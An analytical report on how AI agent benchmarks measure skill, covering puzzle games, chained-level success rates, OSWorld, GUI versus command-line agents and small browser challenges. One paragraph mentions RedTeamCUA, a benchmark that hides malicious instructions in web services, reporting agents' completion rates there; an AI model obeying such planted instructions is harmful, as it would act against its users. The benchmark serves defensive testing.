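Whether a puzzle has dead ends is a poor predictor of success. Agents succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts on the three highest tiers of Nut and Bolt, which has dead ends, and in 6 of 30 on the hard tiers of Rush Hour, Maze Paint and Color Connect, where no move can lose the level. Only Bolt Unscrew stands out, with no successes in ten attempts at its hard tier. It has dead ends too, but the best agent fails half of it and solves all of Nut and Bolt.

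Tier names can also be misleading. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved the nightmare level of Nut and Bolt but only two of its three hard levels, although the human player used 1,106 mouse presses on the nightmare level and 405 on all three hard levels combined.

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 16 objectives and failed only Bolt Unscrew Hard, where it cleared three of eight levels. That would be 93.8% if every objective counted equally, but the benchmark averages within each game first and then across games, as in a genre average. Astra solved one of two objectives in Bolt Unscrew and everything in the other five games, so its score is

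(1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 91.7%.

Its score would be 96.7% if it had instead failed one of the five Nut and Bolt objectives, and 83.3% if it had failed Truck Escape, which has only one objective.

In a second setting, where agents may also write and run code, six of the ten solve every level on the easiest tiers. A benchmark made only of those tiers would score these six equally, but on the harder tiers they complete between 56.8% and 90.0% of the levels.

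### How chained levels magnify small gaps

An agent has to solve up to ten levels in a row to complete an objective. The probabilities multiply, as with the milestones in Crimson Room, so an agent that passes each level with probability p passes n independent levels with probability pⁿ.

Kimi K3 passed 92.6% of the levels it reached in the ten-level objectives. If it had the same chance of passing each level, it would clear all ten 46% of the time. It did so in four of eight objectives.

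The close match is a coincidence, because the levels were not independent. Kimi passed all 40 levels in the four objectives it completed, which were on easy and medium tiers. In the other four, it passed 10 of the 14 levels it reached. At that rate, it would clear ten levels in a row about 3% of the time. Kimi was therefore reliable at some objectives and very unlikely to complete others, rather than having a roughly even chance at each.

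The formula still explains why small differences grow. GPT-6 Sol passed 95.4% of the levels it reached and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.7%, a gap of 3.7 points. In completed objectives, the gap is 11.7 points (82.8% against 71.1%). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a chain can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

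This gives 8 levels for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost 15 for GPT-6 Sol.

Sinha and colleagues warn that real models don't have a constant success rate. When models in their experiments had to keep a running total, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, except in reasoning models. *LEAD* (2026) describes a different exception, in which a model always gets one particular step wrong and so fails the whole chain, however good it is at everything else. Kimi's results and the repeated dead ends in Bolt Unscrew look more like this second pattern.

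Each puzzle level starts with a fresh board, so a clumsy solution to one level affects the next only by leaving less time for it. In ordinary work, early mistakes can do more harm to later tasks. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on everyday projects in which later subtasks depend on earlier decisions and files. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a complete project than on the same subtasks in isolation, and none completed an entire project.

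Chaining also leaves it unclear how agents would do on later levels. An agent that got stuck on level 3 might have solved levels 4 to 10, but they all count as failures in its score. For each agent, levels it never reached made up about two thirds to four fifths of the level completion it missed.

### Equal scores for different reasons

GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash both scored 33.9% without code. Each solved four objectives, and three of these were the same for both. But GPT-6 Luna gave up early in 11 of its 12 failures, while GLM-5.3-Flash ran out of time in 10 of its 12. A longer time limit might help GLM-5.3-Flash considerably but would do little for an agent that gives up early. On the easy tier of Color Connect, GLM-5.3-Flash solved nine of ten levels and GPT-6 Luna solved none.

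Zhang, Tan and colleagues confirmed a difference of this kind with a training experiment. Two small Qwen models solved 1.3% and 0.9% of Sokoban levels when they had to give a complete plan from a picture. The researchers suspected that the first misread the board and the second could not apply the rules. After they trained both models to read boards, the first solved 10.2% of levels, but the second solved none, even though it could now locate objects perfectly. The same training also raised the first model's success on mazes from 13.8% to 67.1%, so the two puzzles require a common ability despite their different rules.

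Agents allowed to run code can reach similar scores in very different ways. They still have to make every move through the interface, but they can copy the board into a program that searches for a solution. In this setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.3%. In 65.7% of its steps, Astra did nothing but look at the screen or use the mouse and keyboard, compared with 8.5% for Sol. Without code, Astra's score stayed the same and Sol's fell to 71.1%.

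Without code, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 47 to 84 tool calls per level in Maze Paint Hard and had solved nine of ten levels when time ran out. With code, it usually transcribed the board, ran a search and replayed the resulting swipes in three or four calls, and it finished all ten levels in 18 minutes. Using code this way is a useful skill, but the game then tests visual planning much less, since the agent needs to see the board accurately and can leave the planning to an algorithm.

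However, the share of steps that involve code doesn't measure how much an agent depends on it. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used only the screen, mouse and keyboard in 11.7% of its steps and Kimi K3 did so in 59.3%, yet both lost about 14 points, or slightly less, without code.

Some apparent differences in ability may also be due to chance, because each agent attempted each objective only once per setting. With code, GPT-5.6 Luna solved five of the ten hard Maze Paint levels but none of the medium ones. Without code, it solved all the medium levels and none of the hard ones. It quit early in all three failed objectives, so they are a poor measure of which mazes it can solve.

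### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why agents fail, the researchers restored 24 unsolvable Bolt Unscrew boards and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue for five minutes. Without a hint, it recovered a playable board in 8 cases. In 16 cases, it wrote that a move had not registered or that it should try another target, as if it had misclicked. When the researchers told it that normal play could no longer complete the puzzle and that it needed to recover, it did so in 23 cases. Also naming the restart button did not improve the result further.

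They conclude that the agent knows how to restart but fails to recognise that the board is lost. This is plausible, especially as the agent never restarted any of 12 solvable boards. But the hint also included an instruction to recover, so the experiment does not show whether the agent recognised the dead end or just followed the instruction.

The same hints had no effect in Nut and Bolt, where three models failed to recover in any of the 27 trials. The trials may exaggerate the difference between the two games, both of which have dead ends. In the main experiment, agents ended 80 of 83 lost attempts at Nut and Bolt with a restart or an undo. The five-minute limit or the different harness may have prevented the models from doing the same in the trials.

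Restarting rarely led to a better plan. Of the 45 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that recovered after a hint, 34 reached another dead end, and none completed the level. The researchers then tested whether memory would help by having agents continue after a restart with no record of the failed attempt, the full record, or their own summary of it. None of the 126 retries succeeded. In all 24 summaries that the researchers examined, the agents blamed faulty execution or missing information and did not mention that the free holes had run out.

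These results show that agents learned little from their failures, but not whether one kind of memory is better than another, because every condition scored zero. Five minutes may also have been too short. GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the first two hard levels when it had an hour in the main experiment, and those levels supplied half of the 24 restored dead ends.

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised its level completion only from 50% to 60%. The increase in correctly stated rules may overstate how much the agent learned, because an agent can repeat a rule from a card without being able to use it. Still, in 7 of the 16 sessions where it stated every rule correctly at the end, it left levels unsolved. Foreseeing that a move will use up the last free hole is much harder than knowing that a screw needs one.

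### One human player

The human results come from one person, who solved all 16 objectives within the time limit but needed 2,500 mouse presses and 52 restarts for Bolt Unscrew Hard. This shows that the objectives can be solved, but not that they are easy for people or that most people could finish them in an hour.

GPT-6 Astra did better than the person in some games and worse in others. On the nightmare level of Nut and Bolt, Astra changed the arrangement of nuts 65 times and never restarted, while the person made 431 changes and restarted 17 times. Astra needed fewer moves than the person in every tier of Maze Paint and Rush Hour. On the fourth hard level of Bolt Unscrew, the person succeeded on the third attempt, and Astra with code succeeded on the eighth. Without code, Astra reached that level with only two minutes left.

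Both games have dead ends, but the researchers suggest that Astra does so well in Nut and Bolt because finished stacks are visible progress, and badly in Bolt Unscrew because the value of a free hole is easy to overlook. Another person might find Nut and Bolt easy and Bolt Unscrew impossible, so these results cannot establish which puzzles are generally harder for people than for agents.

A larger human sample is feasible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public on unfamiliar turn-based games. At the maximum reasoning setting, with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. At the same setting, it scored 62.7% when the harness preserved only the notes it chose to keep. *LongPuzzleBench* ran all its general-purpose agents in the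 same harness, so it is unclear how much of Astra's trouble with Bolt Unscrew comes from the model rather than the harness.

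## Desktop and web benchmarks

Benchmarks for ordinary software usually group tasks by application or website. This grouping is useful to a company that wants an agent for one program, but it is a poor guide to what a task requires, because people do very different work in the same program.

### OSWorld's application groups

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. Testers may leave out the eight that depend on Google Drive. The tasks fall into ten groups. Eight of the groups each cover one application: Chrome (web browsing), Thunderbird (email), GIMP (image editing), VLC (media playback), VS Code (code editing), and LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets), Writer (documents) and Impress (presentations). The other two cover the operating system and tasks that involve several applications.

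Epoch AI quotes several spreadsheet tasks. One is to fill each blank cell with the value above it, which a short script can do. In another, the instruction is to zoom out because the cells are too big to click on. That takes one or two actions and has more in common with zooming out of a web page than with filling cells. A third is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and record the detailed scores, which takes 104 steps, compared with six for the median OSWorld task.

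Overall scores on OSWorld have risen quickly. In 2024, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the corrected version of the benchmark, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and an agent that can also run code at 90.2%. The same month, *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) reported 87.6% for the larger version of an agent that works only with screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

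The leaderboard lists a single success rate for each agent, and published scores by application mostly come from older or smaller agents. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld and on DynamicGUIBench, a new benchmark with the same ten groups. In the new tasks, something important happens between two of the agent's screenshots. For example, a message to refresh the page may appear and then disappear.

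| Group | OSWorld | DynamicGUIBench | Tasks in DynamicGUIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 66.7% | 0.0% | 9 |
| Writer | 56.5% | 7.1% | 14 |
| VLC | 40.4% | 60.0% | 5 |
| GIMP | 34.8% | 22.0% | 10 |
| Operating system | 33.3% | 14.3% | 7 |
| Impress | 31.8% | 0.0% | 7 |
| Chrome | 23.9% | 26.3% | 38 |
| VS Code | 21.7% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Calc | 17.0% | 14.3% | 14 |
| Several applications | 9.2% | 7.5% | 33 |

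The model did best on email in OSWorld but failed every email task in the new benchmark. Its browser score hardly changed. The table shows that an application's score depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose. It doesn't isolate the effect of disappearing messages, because most of the task groups are small and the new tasks may also be harder in other ways.

A breakdown by application can still be useful. The Qwen Team also ran four agents on RedTeamCUA, which hides malicious instructions in web services. The agents completed at least 89% of their assigned tasks on the file-storage service ownCloud and on Reddit, but only 29–48% on the chat service Rocket.Chat. Their overall success rates of 70–81% were lower than their rates on ownCloud and Reddit and higher than their rates on Rocket.Chat. The breakdown shows where the agents had trouble, but not whether the cause was the chat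 interface or the tasks the designers set there.

### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

In 2025, one researcher at Epoch AI reviewed what every OSWorld task required, and a second checked a sample. They found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, such as closing a frozen program from the command line. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts could replace much of the clicking. The evaluation scripts check only the result, so agents lose no points for working this way. Epoch AI saw some models install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when their harness had no tool for running code.

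An overall score therefore guarantees less skill with the interface than it seems to. Suppose an agent solves all of the 45% of tasks that it could largely script. Its success rate on the other 55% is then

(overall score − 45%) / 55%,

and this is the lowest rate consistent with its overall score. For an overall score of 46%, a respectable result in mid-2025, the minimum is about 2%. For 86% it is about 75%. The best current agents must therefore be good at using the interface, but a score from 2025 could mean almost anything. (This is a worst case, and the shares are approximate.)

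Epoch AI also found that interpreting the instructions was often the hardest part of a task. One instruction asks the agent to align a text box to the right, and the two researchers disagreed on whether it clearly referred to the text or the box. An agent that knew the presentation software perfectly could still guess wrong. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, and another 10% or so relied on live websites that can change. Unless the maintainers have since fixed most of these problems, a gap of a few points between agents scoring near 90% may reflect little difference in ability.

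XLANG Lab's successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Each task has one or more of ten labels that describe what makes it hard. In an expense-claim task, for example, the agent must follow a guide, combine receipts with bank records, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about gaps in the evidence.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit on these tasks, 49.5% and 48.9%. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that needed visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where the agent had to ask the user something (52.0% against 43.1%). *OSWorld 2.0* describes these as opposite profiles, but only six tasks are labelled as requiring the agent to ask the user something. Both models are now well behind Claude Opus 5, which has 77.7% partial credit on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld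 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed.

A low score under a label doesn't prove that the labelled difficulty caused it, so the researchers read through runs by three models and recorded whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it. For example, if an agent gives up before the email arrives, its failure doesn't show that it would have ignored the email.

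### The same goals through two interfaces

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compares agents using different interfaces on the same 440 desktop tasks. The tasks cover 18 applications in 12 groups called workflows, such as audio and spreadsheets. Every agent received the same instructions and starting state, and the same program checked the result. GUI agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents had to use a set of ready-made commands for each application and were not allowed to edit the output files directly.

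The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. These agents differ in model as well as interface, so the three models tested with both interfaces give a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% with the screen to 24.3% with commands, Claude Opus 4.7 from 55.9% to 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.1% to 25.2%. The table below shows seven of the twelve workflows, and its last column is for GPT-5.5 after the researchers repaired the commands.

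| Workflow | Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Knowledge | 49 | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
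| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| **All 12 workflows** | 440 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored higher overall when it used the screen than when it used commands, but commands were just as good for visual design and better for 3D models and game development. One of the visual design tasks helps explain the result in that category. It requires a four-page diagram with named boxes and arrows, which takes little visual skill to make if the agent can specify its structure in text. Every command-line agent completed the task, because the commands could create the pages, labels and connections directly. Every GUI agent failed. In the runs that the researchers describe, the agents ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn.

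Missing commands explain many of the command-line agents' other failures. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the evaluation programs checked. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used those programs to find and add what was missing, which raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%. In the knowledge workflow (note-taking and reference software), GPT-5.5 went from solving 11 of 49 tasks to solving 40, so its low score there had mostly been due to missing commands. In the web workflow, it solved six of 17 tasks before and after the repairs, so something else must be causing its failures there. The researchers treat 69.3% as an upper bound because they repaired the commands with knowledge of the tests.

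To find the GUI agents' bottleneck, they also rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to include the menu paths and the order of steps. GPT-5.4 became 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. Not knowing the procedure therefore slowed the agent but caused few of its failures. It must have had more trouble carrying out the steps, such as finding the right control or keeping track of what it had already done.

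However, the workflow labels don't describe what tasks require much better than OSWorld's groups do. Seven of the twelve cover only one application each, so "spreadsheets" just means LibreOffice Calc. The useful information comes from changing the interface and the instructions.

Letting an agent type commands as well as use the screen can lower its score. On MyPCBench, a set of personal desktop tasks, the Qwen Team's agent needed fewer turns with both interfaces (49 on average, down from 64), but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. The team's explanation is that the model hasn't yet learned when to switch between the two.

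### Matched pairs of tasks

A designer can also build pairs of tasks that differ in one demand and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this in LatentGUIWorld, which has three pairs of short tasks and 150 test episodes per task.

In Drag, the agent drags a shape into the outline that fits it. In the ordinary version, the cursor moves over a fixed scene and the shape follows it exactly. In the matched version, the pointer stays in the centre of the screen while the view moves, and the shape moves by

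shape's movement = gain × mouse movement,

where the gain changes from episode to episode and the agent has to work it out. Suppose the outline is 200 pixels away. The agent moves the mouse by 100 pixels and sees the shape move by 50, so the gain is 0.5. The remaining 150 pixels require another 300 pixels of mouse movement.

In Ten-Choice, ten identical objects hide different messages, and the agent points at them until it finds the right one. One version has a fixed view, and the other has a moving view with an unknown gain. In Rotation, the agent turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest. Both versions have an unknown gain, which can reverse the direction, but the shape of the mouse control differs between them.

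The table includes LatentLearner-9B, a small model that the researchers trained on demonstrations of all six tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen-CUA | LatentLearner-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, fixed view | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Drag, moving view | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Ten-Choice, fixed view | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | 56.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
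| Rotation, inner ring | 65.3% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Rotation, outer ring | 56.7% | 16.7% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| **Average** | 63.3% | 41.8% | 32.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-6 Astra always succeeds at Drag when the view is fixed and almost always fails when the view moves. A reader who saw only its average of 63.3% might think it was fairly good at dragging things. An ordinary benchmark would probably group the two versions together, since they have the same goal and objects.

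The pairs are not perfectly matched. The second version of Drag both changes the view and hides the gain, and in some episodes the outline starts off the screen. A third version, with a moving view and a known gain, would show how much each change matters. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by telling Astra that the view would move with it and that it should explore first. On 50 episodes of each task, this raised its success rate from 56% to 82% in Ten-Choice, but only from 2% to 22% in Drag. Failing to recognise the situation was therefore part of the problem, and a larger part in Ten-Choice.

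Another experiment suggests that visual feedback during the drag matters. The researchers trained a version of LatentLearner to perform each drag as a single action, without seeing the screen until it had released the mouse button. It solved every Drag episode with a fixed view and none with a moving view. The version that saw the result of each movement solved 41.3% with a moving view, and further training by trial and error raised this to 92.0%. A small model can therefore learn the task, but LatentLearner was trained on these tasks, so it can't be compared fairly with the general agents.

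### Small challenges for single skills

*WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has more than 50 small browser challenges, each meant to test one skill. The challenges fall into five categories and range from basic actions, such as opening tabs, to arcade games. Twenty people averaged 95.7%, while GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model at the time, scored 41.2%.

Later that year, Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, reported that his company's agent had completed 45 of 53 challenges, or 85%. He sorted the eight failures into three kinds:

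| Kind of difficulty | Failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine visual detail | 5 | Slider Symphony, Color Harmony, Pixel Copy |
| Real-time play | 2 | Brick Buster, Frog Crossing |
| Precise cursor control | 1 | Block Stack |

The agent took three to five seconds per action, while the two arcade games require reactions in under a second. A customer could not have learned from the 85% alone that the agent is unsuitable for anything that needs a quick reaction. But the list does not show that vision was its weakest skill, because Vardanyan doesn't report how many of the 53 challenges depend on fine vision. The five failures could be most of those challenges or a small share.

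The agent and the scoring stayed the same across the challenges, but nearly everything else varied, so explaining why the agent failed requires judgement. Vardanyan counts Slider Symphony as a vision problem, while Thomas and colleagues use it as their example of a test for precise dragging. An agent can fail it because of poor vision or imprecise dragging, and a version that differed only in having larger sliders would help to tell which.

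Some failures are not caused by a lack of skill. In the original tests, Claude lost a point because, unlike the other models, it refused to tick a box falsely confirming that it was human.

### From desktop tasks to games

Skills often carry over between similar kinds of software. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which training data from a second operating system improved a model's performance on the first. Data from another system alone was still a poor substitute for data from the system the model would use.

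Rankings can change even between desktop and web tasks. In the Qwen Team's tests, Qwen-CUA led the desktop benchmark OSWorld with 86.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 (83.4%) and GPT-5.5 (78.7%). The order was reversed on the web benchmark WebArena, where GPT-5.5 scored 68.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 65.6% and Qwen-CUA 64.2%, although these gaps are small.

Agent S2 is a more extreme case. In July 2025 it completed 45.8% of OSWorld's tasks within 50 steps, according to Yutori. On FlashAdventure, its progress averaged 1.2% across 34 games, which adds up to about two fifths of one game.

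The games are harder for every agent, and they also change how the agents rank. With the same 50 steps on OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 35.8% of the tasks and OpenAI's agent 31.3%, both well below Agent S2's 45.8%. On FlashAdventure, however, each made more than ten times as much progress as Agent S2. The choice of model might explain part of this reversal, since Agent S2 is a harness that can run on different models, and its OSWorld score is for a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.
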